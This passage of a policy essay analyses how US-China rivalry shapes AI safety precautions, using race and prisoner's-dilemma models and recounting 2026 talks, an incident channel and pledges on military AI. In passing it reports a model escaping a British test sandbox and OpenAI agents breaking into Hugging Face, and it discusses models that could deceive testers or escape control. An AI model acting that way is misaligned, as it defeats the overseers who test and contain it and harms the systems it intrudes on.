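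Suppose there are two developers, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader would like to take every precaution, but the follower could then overtake it by taking fewer. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under s − D. Its gamble is therefore worth s − D. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The gamble pays whenever se is greater than D, so the leader chooses the highest safety level at which the follower has no reason to try:

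s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1.

With a lead of D = 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity, e | Leader's safety, s | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Nobody has measured e or D for the United States and China, so these percentages illustrate how quickly the danger can grow and are not forecasts. Survival framing raises e, since a government that expects a rival's victory to destroy the nation will rate that victory about as bad as a disaster. But most of the increase in this example comes earlier, as e goes from 0.2 to 0.5, so a government that would merely hate to lose can already make the race very dangerous.

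Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, at which a developer would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. By the same rules, the risk with this lead would stay at 80 per cent, because a follower that has already dropped every precaution can't overtake a leader that keeps s at 0.2, however much it hates losing.

They also give both developers the same e, but only the follower's e enters the calculation, because the leader needs to worry only about whether the follower will gamble. If the two countries felt differently, the leader's precautions would depend on how badly the follower would take defeat. So while American companies are ahead, Chinese leaders who present the contest as a matter of survival would make American developers less careful, and any resulting disaster would start in an American laboratory. If China took the lead, American fear of China would have the same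 effect on Chinese developers.

This result depends on the simplifying assumption that only the winner's AI does any harm, so the follower's lower safety makes no difference. In reality, people also use the follower's AI, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a British test sandbox without being the world's best model.

### More competitors, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when capability varies at random. The table applies their formulas to a case in which the possible range of capability is twice the range of safety, so that skill counts for more than cutting corners:

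| Developers | Enmity, e | No one knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two developers to five raises the risk in every row, at the same level of enmity. In the model, extra developers can reduce the risk only when each knows just its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. So competition among China's many developers could add to the danger even if none of them thought about America.

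More surprisingly, information about rivals can make developers less careful. A developer that knows a competitor is right behind it has a strong reason to drop a precaution, while one that has no idea where it stands would be giving up safety for a small and uncertain gain. If that is right, published comparisons such as Z.ai's table of GLM-5.3 against Mythos 5 may add to the danger, though outside researchers need such figures to judge what a model can do. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy, for its part, makes trust, and therefore agreements, harder to build.

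### When a disaster is worse than defeat

In the model, a disaster is worth 0, so at e = 1 a developer is indifferent between a disaster and losing. A ruling party might prefer losing, because it could survive coming second in AI but not an AI that escaped its control and brought down the state.

Armstrong and colleagues don't vary the value of a disaster, but the change is simple. Let a disaster be worth −d instead of 0. The follower's gamble is now worth (s − D) − d(1 − s + D), and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) − d(1 − s). The two are equal when:

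s = D(1 + d)/e, again with a maximum of 1.

With D = 0.2 and e = 1 as before, setting d at 2 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.6 and so cuts the risk from 80 per cent to 40 per cent. At d = 4 the risk is zero.

Whether developers become less careful therefore depends on how bad defeat looks compared with a disaster. One person can fear both, as Gao Wen's writing suggests. He co-wrote the 2021 paper warning that uncontrolled superintelligence would be catastrophic, and in February 2025 he wrote in the People's Daily that AI was the "strategic commanding height" of competition between major powers. Readers would expect him to want speed if they saw only the article, and caution if they saw only the paper.

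Fear for the Party's rule can also increase or reduce caution. If Chinese leaders believe that their own companies' AI could escape control and threaten the Party, d rises and they have more reason to hold back. But Chen Yixin, the security minister, mostly fears what hostile people will do to the Party with AI. That fear raises e because it makes an American lead more frightening. Analysts who quote Chen as evidence of Chinese caution need to say whose AI he is worried about.

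### The prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept silent than if both betrayed. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the race to AGI has this structure.

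Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is less than a half. Acceleration by either country causes harm c to both, which represents accidents, misuse and war.

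A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), the improvement in its chances multiplied by the value of being first rather than second. If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is less than c, they are in a coordination game with two stable outcomes: both hold back, or both accelerate.

Survival framing lowers B, the value of coming second. Take some illustrative numbers, with A = 10, x = 0.25 and c = 1.5. One country's expected results are then:

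| What the two countries do | Second place worth 6 | Second place worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 8 | 6 |
| It accelerates, the rival holds back | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Both accelerate | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| It holds back, the rival accelerates | 5.5 | 2.5 |

A country that trusts its rival to hold back does best by holding back too if second place is worth 6, but if second place is worth only 2, it does better by accelerating, even if it trusts the rival completely. The technology is equally dangerous in both columns, which differ only in how much the leaders value second place.

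Trust matters even when the rewards favour restraint. In both columns, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same, because it will suffer the harm anyway. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind, not a prisoner's dilemma. America might race because it believes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, but they think these same beliefs imply that racing would risk war and loss of control. If they are right, a government that expects such an advantage should take these risks equally seriously, though governments don't always reason that consistently.

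Abraham and colleagues assume that once one country accelerates, a second doing the same adds no danger, though they admit this may be wrong. If two accelerating countries are more dangerous than one, a country can still make the world safer by holding back after its rival has accelerated, and the case for following the rival is weaker.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which the countries choose repeatedly and AGI might arrive in any round. Until it does, both earn ordinary returns from the AI they have. If AGI seems distant, these returns count for more, and cooperation is easier to sustain as long as steady development brings higher returns in the meantime than rushing. If AGI seems close, the final prize matters more. A government that wants AI mainly for factories and hospitals, as China's published plans suggest it does, should therefore find restraint at the frontier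 easier than one that expects superintelligence in two years. Abraham and colleagues note this difference between the two countries but do not include it in their equations.

Restraint also depends on checking. Abraham and colleagues want each government to be able to verify that the other is keeping to an agreed pace. Evidence that a rival has kept its promise to slow down is a reason not to hurry. It differs from the information found to make races more dangerous, which gives developers a reason to hurry by showing that a rival is close behind. But an inspector who can confirm the promise will often also find out how close the rival is.

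A newer RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about where a race leads. It starts from a single-round game in which America and China would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation can appear only after Root adds existential risks that build up over time, which fits the effect of raising d.

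### "Better dead than Red"

In March 2025, two months after his "AI War" advertisement, Alexandr Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper about the dangers of such a contest (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the Soviet Union would be worse than risking nuclear war. It warns that officials in an AI race could come to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" because falling behind seemed unacceptable. If several powers took the same risk, the combined danger would be greater.

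Taken literally, the slogan describes an e above 1. But people did not always act on it. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, yet Washington and Moscow later signed arms control treaties while each considered the other a mortal threat. The passage is a warning about how officials might reason, and it names no official who has accepted such odds for AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect another form of restraint, which they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that rushes towards superintelligence endangers every other country if it loses control of it, and may be able to dominate its rivals if it succeeds. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project either way, by anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and the threat of sabotage should discourage countries from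 trying.

In the RAND model's terms, a credible threat of sabotage makes acceleration less likely to benefit the side that attempts it. But the threat also gives each side a reason to hide its work and strike early, and in Root's game sabotage is itself the bad outcome. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that still looked harmless, though they think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. By then, the developers would already have made their most important safety decisions.

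### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines how race framing affects rules. It describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a month of extra speed does more for national security than any safety a regulator could provide. This belief makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, regulation slows developers down, and being first makes the country safer overall. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Most of Abiri's evidence comes from American politicians and from American companies asking for lighter regulation.

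Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. This is good evidence that a rival can quickly catch up with published models. It is weaker evidence about the most advanced work, because companies don't publish everything they have and because a model can match a competitor on one test but trail badly on another, as GLM-5.3 did against Mythos 5.

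If second place is only a few months behind first, B is nearly as large as A, and a sensible government has little reason to race. But if leaders believe the winner takes everything, a short lead increases the risk of disaster. With D at 0.05 and e at 0.5, that risk is 90 per cent in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Abiri's evidence should therefore reassure people only if they also accept that the prize is temporary.

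Abiri argues that regulation slows developers only a little, relying partly on companies that say good governance helps them work faster and partly on studies of environmental rules, which generally found small effects on competitiveness. Environmental rules are an imperfect comparison because a car maker can sell a cleaner engine, while an AI company that spends three months looking for hidden deception may find nothing it can sell. If Abiri were entirely right and safety rules did not slow developers at all, the second premise of the race argument would be false, and a well-informed government would gain nothing by dropping the rules. The harm would come from governments that wrongly believed they had to choose between safety and speed.

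Abiri also claims that Chinese leaders present AI as a "zero-sum contest for national survival" and then relax whatever might slow its development. Abiri cites sources including Xi's Politburo speeches of 2018 and 2025, Gao Wen's article and a 2023 speech at the United Nations, in which China's ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony". The sources show rivalry, but nobody mentions survival in the passages Abiri quotes. Abiri treats Xi's 2025 warning about "unprecedented risks" as part of Xi's "battlefield rhetoric", although the warning is a reason for caution. Abiri concedes in a footnote that the evidence on Beijing is more circumstantial than the evidence on Washington because Chinese officials deliberate in secret.

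The chatbot rules of July 2023 are Abiri's main example of China relaxing a restraint. But officials kept the expensive political controls, so the case better fits the narrower claim that fear of falling behind makes it harder to add rules meant only to guard against dangers nobody has yet seen.

### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the same dangers. In essays published in June 2024, he argued that America should race hard because a "healthy lead" would let it slow down at the critical moment and use part of that lead to make superintelligence safe.

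Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the basic idea. At e = 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 80 to 50 per cent. But their formula assumes the leader uses all of its spare lead for safety. A real company could use it to build a stronger model or make money.

How a country gets its lead also matters. Export controls may slow China down and so increase D, but they may also persuade Beijing that America wants to cripple it, which would increase e. If the controls raise D from 0.2 to 0.3 and e from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.4.

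Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes makes the plan harder to carry out. According to Amadori and colleagues, he thought a lead of months might be decisive once AI began to improve itself rapidly. If both sides believe this, the leader will hesitate to give up even one month, and the follower will be desperate just when the leader wants calm. Aschenbrenner saw this problem and proposed that once America was clearly going to win, it should promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the benefits in return for a safety regime. Such a promise would lower e if Beijing believed it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would wait quietly for the offer, and point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator inside America.

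The best evidence for Aschenbrenner's view would be a leading developer that tested for longer as its lead grew and hurried when competitors came close. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos in April 2026 partly fits this pattern, since the company believed nobody else had anything like it. But Anthropic withheld only the product. It continued its research and went on to build Mythos 5. A developer that postponed training its next model because its lead gave it time would be much stronger evidence.

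### Rivalry or talk about rivalry

Perhaps leaders' words make little difference. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states compete because no higher authority protects them, so each has to guard its own relative power. On this view, America and China would race even if every politician spoke mildly about AI. Speeches about survival would be a result of the rivalry, and changing them would not end it.

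This reply is partly right. Countries can have real conflicts of interest, and a rival's new weapon is a threat whatever anyone calls it. But e, A and B all describe what leaders believe would result from losing, and in 2026 nobody knows what would. Winning might mean lasting military dominance, or a few months of better software. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) disputes the idea of a sprint to a finish line and describes a marathon to spread AI through the economy. When the facts are this uncertain, leaders depend more on advisers' stories about what is at stake, and a repeated slogan can make backing down embarrassing.

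Rhetoric can also be an excuse. A company that wants fewer rules may talk about the threat from China without fearing it. Such talk weakens regulation even though it isn't evidence of what the company believes.

The two explanations predict different things:

- If rivalry is the main cause, developers should rush after a rival shows a new capability, even when leaders' language has not changed.
- If rhetoric is the main cause, safety work should shrink after leaders start to speak of survival, even when the rival has done nothing new.
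- If neither matters much, companies should cut the same corners in markets where they have only domestic competitors.

China's reaction to Mythos is closer to the first pattern, since Xi made no new claim that the nation's survival was at stake. But one episode can't rule out an effect from rhetoric, especially since Chinese commentators soon described the tool in terms used for weapons. Separating the effect of rhetoric from that of the rivalry itself would take several cases, and it is harder because leaders tend to change their language just when the rivalry gets worse.

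If rhetoric is largely to blame, politicians could reduce the danger simply by choosing their words better, but if the rivalry itself is to blame, governments need to change what losing would mean. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a form of this for the United States. It proposes making the country more resilient and better able to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. The United States would then have less reason to take risks to come first, because it could survive coming second.

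### Followers and leaders

A country that is behind may have different incentives from one that is ahead. Abraham and colleagues treat their two countries as identical, but they acknowledge that a second mover can have advantages. It can copy methods, avoid failed experiments and learn from accidents. A follower who expects to catch up quickly, as Yu Xiaohui does, has little reason to take a large risk to be first.

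Being behind can also lead a developer to take more risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' version where each developer knows only its own capability, the weakest developers take the fewest precautions because they can win only by cutting back on safety, while a strong developer can be careful and still win. With two developers and e = 1, one whose capability is 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2, while one at 1.6 chooses 0.8.

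Which of these applies to China depends on what Chinese leaders think coming second would mean. Copying is the better strategy if it means using slightly older models in factories, but if it means permanent submission to America, a gamble looks more attractive the further China falls behind.

How developers behave as the gap changes would help to show whether followers mostly gamble or mostly copy the leader. If they mostly gamble, a Chinese company should drop safety tests when it falls further behind and restore them as it catches up. If they mostly copy, it should worry little about the gap and adopt the leader's precautions soon after the leader does. Z.ai's decision to delay GLM-5.3 as the model approached Mythos fits both accounts, because the company was both catching up and imitating Anthropic. A Chinese company that fell far behind and still kept its safety tests would be a more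 useful case.

### Would a controlling state build uncontrollable AI?

One argument is that a government that wants control above all has no use for an AI that disobeys, so the Party would never knowingly build one it couldn't command. In the extended model, that would make d very large for China, and a large enough d can cancel out even extreme enmity.

The model assumes, however, that everyone knows how safe each AI is. An official who believes a system is 95 per cent safe when the true figure is 60 will approve it, no matter how much a disaster would hurt. Self-serving optimism is a particular danger in a bureaucracy where people win promotion by delivering what the leader wants. Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen evidence of it, so fear of it can't restrain them before then.

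A government that wants control can also choose the wrong safeguards. A model that never criticises the Party may look obedient to a censor and still deceive the engineers who test it. And a state can give up control of one thing to keep control of another. The Soviet leadership prized control as much as any government has, but it feared a disarming attack more, so it built the "dead hand" system, which was meant to ensure a nuclear response even if an attack killed the leadership. Rendall and colleagues cite that system as a precedent for automating launch decisions.

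This reply would gain real support if Beijing stopped or delayed one of China's best models while an American competitor was ahead, because the developer could not show that people would be able to shut the model down. A ban on a model for producing insults to the Party would not count, since Beijing already censors model output.

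## What the two governments say to each other and have agreed

In the race models, the risk each country takes depends on what it expects the other to do, and governments base those expectations partly on what the other says. In September 2026, an American company's call for a slowdown led to an angry exchange between Washington and Beijing. Less than two weeks later, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting accidents. Neither agreement limits how fast either country develops AI.

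### From the Beijing summit to the trade talks

Trump and Xi decided to start government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Chinese and American officials had last held such talks in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University finds it remarkable that the world's two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks on the subject.

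Relations were poor in May. A White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

Little happened over the summer. In mid-September, Scott Kennedy of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that the two sides were supposed to have met at least once before Xi's visit to Washington, and that a meeting now looked "entirely unlikely". Officials did discuss AI during trade talks the weekend before the summit. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

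Trade negotiators can probably settle more than the foreign ministry's arms control officials, who have little say over Chinese AI companies. But the negotiators also handle tariffs and chips, so either side could hold up a safety measure to get something else. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, pushed for the incident channel that weekend. Earlier in the summer, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he had floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies.

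### Two weeks in September

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in an essay that AI threatened humanity's existence. He promised to slow his company's work on its most advanced models, and OpenAI and other American competitors promised similar measures. But he argued that democracies should slow down only as far as they could without American companies losing their lead over China, because a Chinese advantage would endanger US national security. He also repeated his call for tighter controls on chip exports.

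Reporters asked Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down or face stricter rules. He answered that America was ahead of China, that he wanted it to stay ahead, and that whoever wins the AI race "wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress would not lead the way on regulating AI safety, and called losing America's edge to China a "national security threat". Both statements appear in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

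On Monday 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. American and Chinese reports differ on whether he meant Amodei, Washington or both.

On the same day, TC260 published its 2026 safety framework, which warns about loss of control. The security minister's article on AI and political security had come out the day before. So Beijing was objecting to Amodei, an American, describing a Chinese lead as one of AI's dangers, not denying the other dangers he described.

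Trump went on to call the warnings a "hoax". On 16 September Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, told a forum in Washington, "You cannot do safety from second place." Anthropic wanted a slowdown and Trump did not, but they agreed America had to stay ahead. A Chinese official who read both would have had little reason to think American opinion was divided on that point.

On 23 September, the day Xi's state visit began, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, addressed the UN Security Council. Altman said that even a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe was unacceptable. The next morning Trump wrote that he would discuss AI with Xi but wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." In *AI arms race takes centre stage as Chinese President Xi and Trump*, Ghobrial (2026) read the post as opposition to any international framework of safeguards.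 In July Xi had asked for more laws, monitoring and emergency planning, so Trump's account of the Chinese position was at best incomplete.

The two governments announced their agreement on the night of 25 September and the following day.

This sequence only weakly supports the idea that each side's framing hardens the other's. Trump used his slogan before Beijing had responded to Amodei and used it again after a very friendly meeting with Xi in November, so Chinese statements do not seem to drive it. Guo rejected the idea of a race and did not promise to win one. The tone got worse for a few days, but no policy visibly changed as a result.

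Restrictions have had clearer effects than race talk. After the November rules on remote access to chips, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xiao Qian worries about a cycle of restrictions and countermeasures. Washington has restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters on security grounds, and Alibaba has banned Claude. Race talk may still matter indirectly, by making it easier for politicians to pass restrictions.

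### Why Beijing suspects a trap

If China and the United States agreed to slow down equally, China would be promising to stay second, because American companies are ahead and have far more computing power. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese companies could use the time to catch up, but export controls would deny them many of the chips they need. In his essay, Amodei recommended the slowdown and the controls together and was open about wanting to preserve the American lead.

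Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". Xiao Qian made a similar argument months earlier in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (Xiao, 2026). Her example was distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. She wrote that American companies have done this to each other, but that Washington treats it as a national security threat when Chinese companies do it. She feared that talk of security would become a tool for excluding other countries.

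The suspicion is reasonable, but it also lets Beijing dismiss almost any American warning about AI as containment, because many of the Americans who warn most loudly also support export controls. Beijing's complaint would be stronger if it had proposed terms of its own. Xiao Qian concedes that, as of the end of August, Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific aims for the talks, which left Americans to shape most of the discussion.

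She suggests that governments avoid new sanctions just before talks. But in November, Washington announced the remote-access rules three days before Trump met Xi.

### Why Washington doubts it could check

Senior American officials doubt that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement with China, according to the Los Angeles Times. Satellites could photograph missile silos during the Cold War, but a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a frontier model or streaming films. A finished model also fits on a few hard drives.

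Chips are easier to count, but American prosecutors say smugglers already get them past export controls. They have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with helping to send Nvidia chips to China, and he has pleaded not guilty. A White House official also accused Moonshot of obtaining chips illegally and using other chips remotely through Thailand, but the Chinese government disputes the accusation. If American agencies cannot find smuggled chips, they have reason to doubt that inspectors could find a hidden data centre.

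The two governments would also have to agree on what inspectors should look for. *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, points out that a deal to slow the race would require both sides to agree on what an unsafe system looks like and what to do about one.

China would have the same difficulty checking on America. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, wants each country to monitor the other so that neither builds self-improving machines. His proposal would require American companies to show Chinese inspectors some of their most valuable secrets, and Washington might object to inspections even more than Beijing would.

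Cost is another obstacle, besides verification. Trump told Fox News after the November summit that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", which even a perfectly verifiable treaty might do.

### One agreement, two names

The September agreement has two parts, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The governments described them in similar terms but disagreed on what to call the technology:

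| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence", or "SI" | China "respects" the American wording, but says AI |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Accidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI incidents |

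The American wording comes from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese version is in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the foreign ministry's statements. When a reporter asked about the new term, the ministry replied that China took the American position seriously and that all sides could keep discussing the matter, but it did not confirm that Xi had agreed to use the term.

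The difference matters less than it seems to, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including chatbots and targeting software. Neither account shows that the two countries have opened talks on machines cleverer than any human, though a foreigner who sees the American name could easily think they have.

The incident channel is the more practical part. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who asks what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. It is unclear how one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, a quick call from Washington might stop Beijing from retaliating for what it took to be an act of war.

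A hotline between the two governments would work only if the caller knew what had happened. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI did not realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July until Hugging Face told it. Until then, nobody in Washington would have had anything to report. Beijing would also have to believe the caller, and it might not, because a government that had ordered a cyberattack would be tempted to blame a runaway agent.

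Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify, and who would answer the call on each side. Xiao Qian recommends starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies and building a fuller system later. She adds that governments have the power to handle a crisis, but most people who understand frontier models work in companies and universities, so whoever answers the call will need quick access to an engineer.

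### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the new dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing test methods would be valuable because a laboratory can copy a good test without revealing its own model.

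Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, within the promised month. Press accounts of the summit do not describe a separate officials' session under the dialogue's name, or any exchange of test methods. If such a session took place, neither government gave it much publicity.

The leaders' conversation produced general statements. According to the Chinese account in Global Times, Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day. He had told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least some minimum limits, but when asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

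Bessent made the most specific claim on 20 November, when he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Xi's words about human control are compatible with Bessent's claim, but he did not mention weapons.

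In the same interview Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He saw no contradiction, and told CNBC that keeping a person involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". That is true of a decision to launch missiles, but less true of testing a model before release, because a company in a race would rather save the time that testing takes.

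### Military AI and nuclear weapons

Talk of survival is most literal in nuclear strategy. A government that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack may want computers to detect the attack and help it respond within minutes. A false alarm could then start a war neither side wanted.

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was their first such commitment, and they gave up little by making it, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. It also left a large gap, because a president could personally order a launch after an AI warning system mistook something harmless for incoming missiles, and still comply with the Lima statement.

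China's record at international meetings on military AI is mixed, and so is America's:

| Date and place | Document | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023, The Hague | Call to action on responsible military AI | Joined | Joined |
| September 2024, Seoul | Blueprint for action | Declined | Joined |
| November 2024, Lima | Human control of nuclear use | Agreed | Agreed |
| February 2026, A Coruña | Declaration on military AI | Declined | Declined |
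| November 2026, Shenzhen | Unwritten understanding on major military action | Agreed, according to Bessent | Agreed |

The Seoul blueprint also called for human control over nuclear weapons. China declined to sign it, but two months later agreed to much the same principle with Biden, so its refusal in Seoul is weak evidence that it rejected the idea. It may have disliked other parts of the text, or preferred to deal with Washington directly.

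In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China asked countries, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. How much this would restrict them depends on which weapons count as outside human control. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China listed the basic features of the weapons it had in mind, including that nobody could stop them once they had started and that they could teach themselves abilities beyond what people expected. Few generals would want such weapons, so a ban on them would leave armies free to build almost any autonomous weapon they do want.

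Bessent's wording is also unclear. He said that people should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, but also that AI should not act alone in "major" military actions. The first rule would cover a single drone that picks a target, while the second might not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

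Meanwhile, both militaries are moving towards faster, more automated warfare. Five days after Xi left Washington, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026). The Bloomberg article reported that at least seven Chinese university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster so that it can act before an opponent does.

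Liao also fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An officer with thirty seconds to approve a strike is involved in the decision but can't check much. The faster one army's system works, the less time the other army's officers will have, and this pressure exists whether or not their leaders talk about a race.

In September, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This may do more to prevent accidental war than the promises about human control, because a general who can telephone the other side can check an alarm, whether a person or a computer raised it.

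### What experts have worked out already

Scientists and former officials have talked more than the two governments have. In "Track II" dialogues, people without official authority try out ideas that their governments may later take up. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution have run one on AI and national security since 2019. In another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, prominent Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing in March 2024 and set "red lines" more specific than anything the two governments have agreed to. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

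Xiao Qian cites these exchanges as evidence that the main obstacles to official progress are political. Her proposals for the government talks include protecting some critical infrastructure from AI-enabled cyberattacks, drawing up voluntary lists of unacceptable uses, and setting up a technical group to compare ways of testing models. She expects the most promising area to be preventing criminals and terrorists from misusing AI, since neither government wants them to build a biological weapon.

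She may be too optimistic about the technical side. The scientists could agree that an AI must not improve itself without approval because they did not have to decide how much AI help with writing code counts as self-improvement. By 2026 American and Chinese companies were both using AI to build newer AI models, and a regulator would have to define self-improvement precisely.

Experts also find it harder to meet. Xiao Qian writes that researchers worry that taking part could harm their careers, their employers or their chances of travelling, and she recommends meeting online or in third countries. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered an October discussion at Brookings about how the official talks could work, so experts on both sides still have governments to advise.

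### Cooperation, show or excuse

On a hopeful reading, cooperation has survived the rivalry. The leaders met three times between May and November, agreed on the channel within two weeks of the September quarrel, and met again days after new chip restrictions. Fudan University (2026) credited the May summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. Xiao Qian expects talks only to keep the competition from causing avoidable crises, not to end it, and the record is consistent with that modest aim.

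Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead gives him room to approve the talks. In September, Chan had told the Los Angeles Times that China seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind. If he is right about both, the talks depend partly on America's lead, and a Chinese breakthrough could make Washington less willing to continue. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

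Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security had doubted that Beijing would want to negotiate while it was behind. A week later Beijing agreed to talk, but it accepted no limit on its own models, so the agreement does not prove him wrong.

Sceptics can point out that the agreements require little. Scott Kennedy thought before the September summit that a lack of guardrails "likely suits both Trump and Xi just fine". CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing wanted to gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls, which gives it a reason to keep talking, whatever the subject. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the three, but told Bloomberg that summits would not change America's choice to compete (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, The Straits Times).

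The result was better than Kennedy's remark suggested, since the two governments agreed on a channel a week later. But nobody has staffed or defined the channel, so it is still mostly an announcement. Evidence that officials had used it, even in a drill, would be a stronger sign of progress than another summit.

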